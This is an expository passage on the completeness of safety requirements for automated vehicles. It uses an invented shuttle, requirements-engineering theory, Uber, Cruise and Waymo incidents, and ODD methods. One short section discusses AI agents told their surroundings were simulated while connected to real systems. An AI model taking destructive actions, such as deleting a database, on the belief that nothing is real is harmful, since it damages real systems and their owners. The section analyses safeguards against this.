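The question of what risk limit is acceptable leads to **societal completeness**. ISO 26262, as quoted by Poddey and colleagues, defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Developers also have to defend their judgement of acceptable risk to others. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international regulation requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles, and that people understand the word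 "safety" in different ways. The German paper *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022) says that companies releasing such vehicles must be able to assess risks by how far society accepts them.

By this standard the shuttle's requirements are incomplete. Many countries require a driver who has hit someone to stop and help, and even if the yearly total was within a limit, few people would accept a vehicle that dragged its victim. But most expectations of this kind are unwritten, so developers have no list to check. They could ask police officers and paramedics what should happen after a collision, and might well hear about people trapped under vehicles even if they hadn't thought of that case.

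### How adding a requirement can create a contradiction

Once the developers know about the omission, they can write the missing requirement:

- R4: the shuttle shall not move while a person is under it.

R3 and R4 are compatible on any journey without a collision. But if someone is under the shuttle and stays there, R3 requires the shuttle to move within 60 s and R4 forbids it to move. The developers have made the set more complete but have also introduced a contradiction.

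Zowghi and Gervasi's gate has the same problem. The requirements keep it locked unless someone swipes an authorised card. The customer then decides that anyone may enter in an emergency, so the requirements are still consistent but no longer complete. Adding "on emergencies, the gate must be opened" makes them complete again, but the gate must now be both open and locked if there is a fire and nobody has swiped a card. Zowghi and Gervasi resolve this by adding an exception for emergencies to the older rule. The shuttle's developers can make the same repair by having R3 apply only when nobody is under the vehicle.

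Each requirement rules out some courses of events, so adding one can only reduce the number that remain. With fewer left, it is more likely that all of them satisfy the goal, as goal completeness requires, but it is also more likely that none are left, which makes the set inconsistent. Deleting a requirement has the opposite effect. If the developers removed R4 to end its conflict with R3, the set would be consistent again, but the person underneath would be back in danger. Developers can check for contradictions by comparing the requirements with one another and with the domain assumptions, but checking completeness always requires an external reference.

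Zowghi and Gervasi define correctness in two ways. Formally, it is the combination of consistency and completeness, while for the customer it means that the system achieves the goals of the business. They connect the two by treating development as a series of versions, starting from the customer's goals, B, and ending with the final specification. Each version has requirements Rᵢ and a description of the domain Dᵢ. At every step the developers show that the new requirements and domain description are consistent with each other and that

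Rᵢ₊₁ ∪ Dᵢ₊₁ ⊨ Rᵢ ∪ Dᵢ

The new version entails everything in the previous one. Since entailment is transitive, the final specification and domain description together entail B. This divides one large proof into smaller ones, each of which checks a new version against the previous one.

The method assumes that B is correct, and Zowghi and Gervasi leave its correctness to the customer or to whoever first collected the requirements. If B for the shuttle mentions only collisions, the developers can prove every step and still miss R4. Zowghi and Gervasi also propose measuring completeness as the share of the reference's statements that the new version entails, but they caution that this number does not reflect how important each statement is. A shuttle specification that entails 99 of 100 safety goals scores 0.99 whether the missing goal concerns a door chime or a person under the wheels.

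### The case against absolute completeness

Absolute completeness would mean that the requirements leave out nothing that matters to safety, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The argument that developers cannot establish this in an open context has five premises:

1. An absolutely complete set covers every circumstance in which the system could cause harm.
2. An open context has infinitely many features, and new ones keep appearing.
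3. Developers can write only finitely many requirements, so they have to divide the context into a part that is relevant to safety and a part that is not.
4. Anything physically possible can happen, so any such division may leave something harmful in the part they ignore.
5. Nobody has a complete description of the context against which to check the division.

It follows that nobody can show a set of requirements to be absolutely complete. Premises 2 and 5 come from Poddey and colleagues' account of open contexts. Premises 3 and 4 come from *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* by Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2021). They call every division into relevant and irrelevant parts "inherently wrong" but accept that a finite ODD needs one. They point out that even for a motorway, developers can overlook cyclists and pedestrians because the law bans them there.

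"Inherently wrong" is too strong if it means that every division omits something dangerous. Most of what developers ignore probably is irrelevant, although it is hard to be sure about any particular item. A shopfront's decoration seems harmless, for example, but a life-size poster of a person can make the shuttle brake. Marko and colleagues themselves think that developers can identify the relevant conditions on motorways with high confidence, and that city traffic is much harder. The argument shows that some doubt will always remain, but not how much.

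Leveson also thinks absolute completeness is probably unattainable, and often unnecessary and uneconomical. A specification can instead be sufficiently complete, meaning it distinguishes acceptable systems from unacceptable ones in the respects that designers and customers care about. For a safety-critical system, a hazard analysis can identify those respects.

### "The shuttle shall cause no harm"

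A sceptic could object to the whole argument by proposing a single requirement, that the shuttle shall cause no harm. This requirement is finite and covers every circumstance, including a person underneath the shuttle and dangers that nobody has imagined. Premise 3 assumes that developers must first decide which circumstances are relevant, but with this requirement they would not have to.

The sceptic is right that such a requirement is complete, but only trivially, and nobody could verify that the shuttle meets it. A tester would have to know every way the shuttle could cause harm, which is the knowledge that developers lacked. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a passenger's bruise from emergency braking counts as harm, or who causes the harm when someone runs into the road. If someone steps out 5 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h, the shuttle covers 3.5 m before it starts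 to brake. Stopping in the remaining 1.5 m would take a deceleration of about 16 m/s², far more than its tyres can deliver. If a collision in that situation counts as harm caused by the shuttle, no shuttle travelling at that speed could satisfy the requirement.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists completeness as one of three properties that safety requirements need. They must also be valid, meaning they cover the behaviour needed to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and well-defined, which includes being feasible. A catch-all requirement is not well-defined. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* adds that engineers who test a requirement in simulation must be able to observe and measure its key elements, and a catch-all fails this condition too.

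The impossibility argument therefore needs a narrower conclusion: in an open context, developers cannot have a set of requirements that is both absolutely complete and verifiable. In practice they trade one property against the other. The requirement about people under the shuttle could take several forms, from the broadest to the easiest to test:

- The shuttle shall not move when its movement could injure someone. This also covers a passenger's coat caught in the door, but a tester cannot try every such case.
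- The shuttle shall not move while a person is under it. A tester can place dummies under it in many positions, but the coat is no longer covered.
- After a collision, the shuttle shall not move until a human operator has confirmed that nobody is under it. This is simple to test, but it omits a child who crawls under a parked shuttle to fetch a ball.
- The shuttle shall hold its brakes while the underbody sensor reports an object longer than 20 cm. An engineer can test this on a bench, but it gives no protection to someone the sensor misses.

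Developers can combine these versions by keeping a broad requirement as the goal, giving the narrow ones to the teams building the shuttle, and arguing that the narrow ones entail the broad one under stated assumptions. If they rely on the last version, one assumption is that the sensor detects everyone who could be underneath. The trade then becomes a question about K, which they can investigate with evidence about the sensor.

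### Which omissions are defects

People also add requirements after a project has begun, and it would be unreasonable to call a specification incomplete every time someone wants a new feature. *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, by Berry, Lucena and colleagues, offers a way to distinguish new features from omissions. It defines a system's scope as the set of requirements the system implements. A further requirement is scope-determined if something already in the scope needs it to function correctly. Otherwise, it is scope-determining.

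Their example is a calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Exponentiation is scope-determining, because the four operations work without it and adding it makes a different calculator. A check that the divisor is not zero is scope-determined, because division fails without it. This check was part of the scope from the start, even if nobody had written it down. For the shuttle, carrying parcels would be scope-determining, but R4 is scope-determined because pulling over after a collision cannot work properly without it.

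Completeness can also be judged against the completion of a scope, which is the scope together with all the requirements that follow from it. To find the completion, analysts use methods such as hazard analysis to work out what else each requirement, or combination of requirements, implies. They add the new requirements and repeat until a round produces nothing new. The repetition matters because exceptions can have exceptions. For example, R4 forbids the shuttle to move while a person is under it, but the shuttle may need to move if it has stopped on a railway crossing. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may not find every scope-determined requirement, and that analysts still need skill and luck.

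The available data suggest that most missing requirements are scope-determined. *SE463 Software Requirements* (Berry, 2025) presents an analysis of 134 reports of defects caused by missing requirements, from 16 software projects at one company. An expert who had worked there judged that 96.3% were due to missing scope-determined requirements. The proportion was almost the same whether projects tried to specify everything first or specified as they went along. All the software was commercial, so the figure may not apply to vehicles.

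The classification also depended heavily on who made it. The expert counted only 5 of the 134 missing requirements as scope-determining, whereas three researchers who did not know the business counted 9, 41 and 48. Deciding what a function needs to work correctly requires knowledge of its environment. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 75 papers on such knowledge and describes it as often tacit, meaning that people have it but have not written it down.

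For an automated vehicle, the distinction between absolute completeness and completeness relative to a scope is more useful when developers define the scope narrowly. If the scope is to drive safely from one place to another, almost every safety requirement follows from it, and finding them all is as hard as finding an absolutely complete set. A scope limited to one mapped route at 25 km/h implies fewer requirements, and analysts can walk the route to look for them.

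## Accidents and recalls that exposed missing requirements

Analysts who walk a route find only the omissions they think of. Accidents, investigations and recalls reveal others. A single accident can prove that a set of requirements was incomplete, but it cannot show how many gaps remain, because investigators learn only of gaps that some event exposed, and mostly of those that led to an injury, a police citation or publicity.

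An accident may happen because a requirement was missing, because the system failed to meet a correct requirement, or because a domain assumption was false. Companies rarely publish their requirements, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause from accident reports and recall filings.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

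The software predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were not near a crossing, although it could still extrapolate their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It detected her 5.6 s before impact, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, discarding her earlier positions at each change. Until the last moments it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, and it placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 s before impact.

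A missing requirement and a perception failure therefore both contributed. The missing requirement was a failure of environment completeness relative to the ODD, because Uber tested on city streets by day and night, where people also cross away from crossings.

The emergency braking rules also had a gap, because none required the car to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s², so with 1.2 s left the car could not have reached that limit even without the delay. It hit the woman at about 63 km/h. The rules gave a response for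 every case and would have passed a check for internal completeness.

Uber knew that people might cross the road away from crossings. Its instructors trained operators to watch for them, and operators met them on the road. A reviewer with a hazard list could have marked this hazard as covered by the operator, on the assumption that she would pay attention. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also noted that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so Uber could have foreseen that operators would sometimes be inattentive.

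Uber then changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, to keep an object's position history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. It raised the limit on braking jerk to 20 m/s³ and stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking. It also put a second person in the car and cut the top test speed from 72 to 40 km/h. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This result is good evidence that the changes fixed the known omission but weak evidence about other omissions, because the developers already knew which accident they had to prevent.

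### Moving off after an impact

The invented shuttle had no requirement to stay still with a person underneath until its developers added R4, but the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 already had a rule for staying still after some collisions. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

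A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m.

Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis of the causes by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had misjudged the woman's position and classified the collision as a side impact, for which the set response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where that manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The software never recognised that the woman was under the car. The car stopped because her body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

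On this account, the car was required to stay put but failed to do so because its information was wrong. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the case is what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency, since Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman also considers the strategy itself inadequate. The pull-over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Koopman would have the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move at all until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous.

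Koopman's diagnosis is more convincing. Cruise's rules were safe only on the assumption that the software could tell a frontal impact from a side impact, but the car's body partly blocked its laser sensors where it hit the woman. Without that assumption, the rules did not guarantee the goal that the car would injure nobody by moving off, so goal completeness failed. Societal completeness also failed, since Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

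An earlier omission is easier to classify. The software checked whether the woman or the other car would cross the robotaxi's path, but it did not consider that they might hit each other, even though its predictions were consistent with such a collision almost two seconds beforehand. When discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman through such an impact, some Cruise staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' judgements of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

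The recall covered 950 units and changed only the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise stated that the updated car would have stayed still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so at that rate they would be expected to have had between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. The flaw could easily have stayed hidden for longer, and 5 million miles was too short a distance to show how many equally rare flaws remained.

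### Stopped school buses

Before the accident, stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of blocked traffic may have influenced the decision to make the cars pull over so quickly. A rule against getting in the way also caused trouble for Waymo. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo designed its cars to do so, but in autumn 2025 some drove on while the signals were still active.

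Waymo gives the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had also designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove off to make way.

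Both requirements existed, but the developers had missed that staying stopped must take precedence. The filing does not reveal whether they had set the wrong order of priority or none at all. It does state that the rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release, so the flaw may have been present for some time without any effect, until a change elsewhere in the software exposed it. Societal completeness failed because a car could break the law while following its own rules.

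NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November so that they no longer prioritized making way over staying stopped, and in December it decided to conduct a recall. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. But in a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district described a car passing a stopped bus while a student was still in the road, and complained that Waymo's updates were not working as intended.

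On 12 January 2026, after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

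Here the car initially stopped as required, but the assumption that remote staff would answer correctly was false. In its preliminary account of March 2026, the NTSB gave no probable cause and did not settle whether the design was at fault for letting one person's answer override what the car's own sensors could detect.

### Many cars asking for help at once

Waymo's cars also consulted remote staff about traffic lights that had lost power. The cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, but they could ask for confirmation first. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in already congested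 streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The rule was sound for a single car at a single junction, but a requirement on the whole fleet seems to have been missing, because the scheme worked only if requests for confirmation were spread out over time. Suppose that 500 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 s. About four people can keep up. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the same fleet needs 50 people. A world model with only one car cannot represent this problem, so the requirements could be complete relative to that model and the streets could still be blocked. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked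 in smaller power cuts.

The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting in a queue and how many could not reach anyone. Cars that had lost contact would need a different requirement for what to do when no answer arrives. If that requirement was missing, the omission was a failure of internal completeness under Leveson's rule that every state needs a response to missing input.

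During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to park, partly to keep them out of emergency vehicles' way. It then began giving cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next power cut. An earthquake or a flood could produce a similar surge for other reasons, and Axios warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could then block the roads.

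### Floods and roadworks

Flooding led to a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles in May 2026. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h) detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and drove on into the flooded section. Since the car had detected the water, the fault appears to lie in the response the developers had specified. This is an inference, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) leaves the cause blank.

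While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. In terms of K, S ⊢ R, this strengthened the assumptions K and left the specification S unchanged. The smaller ODD can make the requirements complete again in the environment sense, but only if the controls keep cars off every such road before it floods.

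On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. That wording leaves open whether the requirements were defective. A wrong priority is a defect in the requirements, whereas failing to recognise the zone means the car did not meet a requirement that may have been adequate. The filing is clearer about six earlier events in Phoenix, in which the cars did not recognise signs closing the motorway ramps.

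The new software addresses both possible explanations by improving recognition and changing the order of priority. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. This last requirement is useful whichever explanation is right, because it does not require certainty about where the car is.

### A simulation that was real

Software agents depend on domain assumptions too. In 2026, models from the AI company Anthropic had instructions that described their surroundings as simulated when they were connected to real systems. Actions such as deleting a database are harmless in a simulation but can do real damage outside one, so any safety requirement that relied on the simulation rested on a false assumption.

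Developers can make such an assumption true by cutting the connection to real systems, or they can require the agent to stop when it finds evidence that its surroundings are real. The requirement to stop works only if the agent recognises that evidence, whereas cutting the connection protects real systems even if the agent misjudges where it is.

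## Arguing completeness by dividing up the operating environment

In several of these cases, the system met a kind of situation for which nobody had written an adequate requirement. Developers can try to prevent such gaps by dividing the whole operating environment into classes and deriving requirements for each one. The shuttle's developers might classify every situation by the light, the road surface and the position of the nearest person. One class would be "dusk, wet road, person at the kerb", and one of its requirements might be to slow to 15 km/h.

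The reasoning is a proof by cases. Let E be the environment and C₁ to Cₙ the classes. Suppose that

E = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

and that the requirements ensure acceptable behaviour in every situation in each class. They then ensure it throughout E, which is environment completeness. Covering E is easy, because developers can always add a class for everything else. The argument also needs four premises that are harder to establish:

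- The attributes that define the classes include everything that affects safety.
- Situations in the same class are similar in risk, so one set of requirements suits them all.
- The class for everything else has a requirement that the system can carry out safely.
- The system can tell when it has left its ODD.

### Lists of conditions

Developers of road vehicles can start from the standard list of attributes in ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which divides operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the road users and the vehicle itself.

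ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the vehicle will work, including those the ODD may exclude, such as ice. According to ISO, no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, so the vehicle needs fallback manoeuvres for when it leaves the ODD. Using this taxonomy therefore does not prove that the attributes are complete.

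The British standards body BSI published a similar taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020, and it informed the international standard, ISO 34503. *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to using ISO 34503. It also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, so the international list needed supplementing within two years of its publication.

Another widely used list comes from the German research project PEGASUS, which arranged driving scenarios in six layers. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) lists them as road topology, infrastructure, temporary changes, dynamic objects, environmental conditions and digital information. A reviewer working through these layers would have had reason to ask about motorway lanes closed with cones (a temporary change) and the loss of mobile phone networks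 (digital information). But listing pedestrians under dynamic objects does not prompt a reviewer to ask about a pedestrian underneath the car.

Felske and colleagues found that the six layers, which could have looked complete to a road engineer, were not enough for farm vehicles, because farm work changes the field. A harvester turns standing crops into stubble as it drives, so conditions differ between the start and end of a job. They added a seventh layer for the work process, in which developers state what triggers each change and when that change ends.

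Felske and colleagues check an ODD by repeatedly comparing it with scenarios built from the seven layers and revising it until they find no more gaps or inconsistencies. This can catch an attribute that appears in a scenario but not in the ODD. However, developers derive both from the same use cases, so anything missing from the use cases may be missing from both. Felske and colleagues demonstrate the method on constructed examples and do not measure how many omissions it finds.

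An ODD also needs a rule for conditions that it does not mention. Felske and colleagues adopt two modes from OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs. In restrictive mode, anything unspecified is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside. Suppose the shuttle's ODD does not mention smoke. In restrictive mode, the shuttle has to detect smoke and respond to having left its ODD. In permissive mode, it has to drive safely through smoke that its developers never considered. Restrictive mode is more cautious, but it still relies on the shuttle detecting conditions that its developers did not list.

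### Drawing the boundary from data

Most ODDs give a range for each attribute, such as a maximum speed and a minimum visibility, but some combinations within those ranges may still be unsafe. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operation instead of asking experts to write down every such combination. Each recorded condition becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the values of all N functions into one score:

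α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recordings near x each contribute 0.6 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold that the developers set using held-back recordings.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems for avoiding collisions between aircraft, for which they already knew the correct ODD. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside that ODD. But it accepted only 46% to 66% of the conditions inside the ODD, depending on the system and the threshold, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it. The method is therefore more likely to exclude a condition wrongly than to accept one wrongly, which is safer if the system has a safe way to stop operating.

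A simpler method, the convex hull, draws the smallest boundary without inward dents around all the recordings, so it includes any unvisited region between them. When the researchers removed one region from the data, the convex hull still classified 54.7% of test points from that region as inside the ODD, compared with 4.2% for their method. Marking the region's recorded points as outside the ODD reduced their method's figure to 0.55%.

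Christensen and colleagues caution that their ODD shows where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the shuttle had regularly passed a school too fast without hitting anyone, those speeds would be inside its ODD. The method also uses only attributes that someone chose to record, so it can improve the boundary between known conditions but cannot reveal a missing attribute.

### Two questions and four states

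Developers can avoid long lists by dividing operation with yes-or-no questions. *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)*, by Birch, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), divides operation by whether the automated driving feature is active and whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. They developed the scheme for MISRA, a consortium that writes guidelines for the motor industry. Their example is a feature that takes over driving in highway traffic jams, in clear weather and behind another vehicle. The table gives some of the safety claims they derive.

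| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature active** | It keeps its lane, keeps a safe distance and avoids obstacles | It detects the exit in time, then hands over to an alert driver or reaches a minimal risk condition |
| **Feature inactive** | It takes control only when the driver asks and is ready | The driver cannot activate it |

Every moment of operation falls into one of the four states if both questions have definite answers. Birch and colleagues also examine the eight transitions in which one answer changes, such as when visibility suddenly drops while the feature is driving. They claim, for example, that the feature will never take the vehicle out of the ODD by leaving the highway.

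MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes the model as helping engineers reason about completeness when they define behaviour. The model works well for modes of operation, because a developer who had considered only normal driving would find three states and eight transitions without any claims. It helps much less within normal driving. The Uber and Cruise accidents and Waymo's failures at school buses all happened with the automation active and apparently inside the ODD, so a reviewer could have checked all four states without finding the missing requirements.

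### An office robot

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) extends the ODD to any autonomous system, under the name operational domain model. Developers using the method argue that the model includes every element of the environment that could affect safety, that it describes each in enough detail, and that they have identified the relevant scenarios. Since no list of scenarios for an urban street can be exhaustive, the evidence for these claims comes from expert review, simulation and comparison with field data.

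To find hazards, they examine each decision the system makes and combine the real state of the world, the system's belief about it and the options available. For a robot that may have an object in its path, the object is present or absent, the robot believes it is present or absent, and the robot can continue, slow down, steer round it or stop, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cases. In one case, the object is present but the robot believes it is absent and continues at the same speed, which leads to a collision. In another, the robot sees the object and stops, but may block somebody's way.

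In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins worked through a real design at the University of York, a robot that carries small packages around an office building. They started with broad categories of objects, such as furniture and moving objects, and added detail only when a safety analysis showed that it mattered. They rejected listing every object with its size, colour and texture, because most of that detail would not affect safety.

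The analysis suggested that some static objects would be hard for the robot's sensors to detect. The team tested the sensors on three of them (a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container) under different levels, angles and colour temperatures of light. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions, so the team derived a requirement for the minimum set of sensors that must be working when there is no light. The team also added the three objects and the lighting conditions to the model, which at first had included only features such as rooms, walls and doors.

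Osborne and Hawkins also define a reduced domain, in which the robot can continue with restrictions such as a lower speed. The robot enters this domain when, for example, the light level is 11 lux or less. If the lights and the infrared camera both fail, the robot is effectively blind, so the developers need to monitor the light level, the lights and the camera.

Starting with broad categories keeps the analysis manageable, but completeness then depends on the analysts suspecting what might cause problems. The team tested a transparent container because someone had realised it might be a problem. Osborne and Hawkins had applied their approach only to this system and planned to try it on others.

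### From conditions to required behaviour

Even a perfect list of conditions would not specify what the system should do in them. For example, "dusk, wet road, person at the kerb" describes a situation but doesn't include the requirement that the shuttle slow to 15 km/h. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that ODDs generally specify where an automated vehicle may operate but not what it must be able to do there.

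Shinde and colleagues at Torc Robotics list 21 behaviours. Eight are for highways, eight for cities and five for hubs, the depots where vehicles queue and dock. Each behaviour has a trigger, conditions for starting and ending it, and measures of success. Combining a behaviour with ODD conditions produces a testable requirement, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of 2 s.

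They describe the list as illustrative and know of no published way to measure how much of such a list a set of tests covers. They also leave the transitions between behaviours unspecified, even though requirements can fail at these transitions, as they did with Waymo's cars at school buses.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the shuttle's developers choose 20 attributes with four values each. This gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible combinations. Simulating one combination per second, it would take about 35,000 years to test them all. No one could write or review separate requirements for that many classes, either.

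There are far fewer pairs of values. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 190 × 16 = 3,040 pairs of values. Each test sets all 20 attributes and so covers 190 of them. Software can therefore fit all 3,040 into a few dozen tests. If the developers also want to test each of 21 behaviours with every value of every attribute, they need at least 21 × 4 = 84 tests.

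Covering all pairs supports only the claim that any two listed values have occurred together at least once. This helps developers find missing requirements by making them consider combinations they might not have thought of, such as a steep slope with wet leaves. It will also reveal any failure that always happens when two particular values occur together.

Testing every pair of conditions gives much weaker evidence about failures that need three. The York robot goes blind only when low light, failed lights and a failed camera coincide, and a set of tests could cover every pair of these without combining all three. Any three of the shuttle's attributes have 4³ = 64 combinations of values, and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them, so more than half remain untested. Tests can also miss occasional failures, since a detector that fails to detect 5% of people in some condition has a 95% chance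 of passing a single test in that condition.

### Differences within a class

A test of one situation is good evidence about the rest of its class only if the situations are alike. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) therefore says that developers should keep dividing the environment until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each class. Wiesbrock concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources.

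Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of classes that are too broad. "Door" is too broad for a robot with a laser scanner, because the scanner may not detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they separate children from adults. They also warn that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. Giving each of the 20 attributes five values instead of four would multiply the number of combinations by about 87.

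Suppose that at dusk the shuttle's detector misses one in 1,000 people wearing light coats and one in 20 wearing dark coats, and that a tenth of people wear dark coats. Overall, it misses about one person in 170. If the developers treat everyone at dusk as one class and test only with light coats, they will think the miss rate is about a sixth of what it is. They may then set a speed limit for dusk that is adequate for people in light coats but too high for people in dark coats.

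Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability to every class. Developers state how often each value occurs and describe how the attributes depend on one another, either directly or with causal models. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and developers choose tests at random in those proportions. Wiesbrock shows why the proportions matter using the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. Tests that cover all pairs of values have the same problem, because they do not reflect how often each value occurs.

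A probabilistic ODD lets developers estimate how much of the shuttle's operation falls into classes whose requirements they doubt. This moves the argument towards risk completeness, although the probabilities do not show how severe a failure would be. Random tests are also likely to miss rare situations. If one situation in a million involves a person lying in the road, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of including one, whereas tests of all pairs will include several if "lying down" is among the listed postures. It therefore makes sense to test all pairs to search for missing requirements and use random samples to estimate failure rates, although neither method helps with a posture that nobody listed.

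### A requirement for everything else

Unlisted situations fall into the class for everything else. The usual requirement for this class is that the system reach a minimal risk condition, which for the shuttle could mean braking within R2's limit and stopping. Engineers can test this response, and the shuttle can carry it out without knowing what has gone wrong. The frequency of situations in test drives that fit no listed class gives some indication of how often the shuttle would have to rely on this response.

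But stopping can be dangerous on a railway crossing or in rising water, so Hawkins and colleagues want developers to work out a response that suits the system and its surroundings. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise again, but a car can do nothing about extreme weather. A drone blown out to sea by a storm should not simply land. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse such cases in advance only if they can imagine them.

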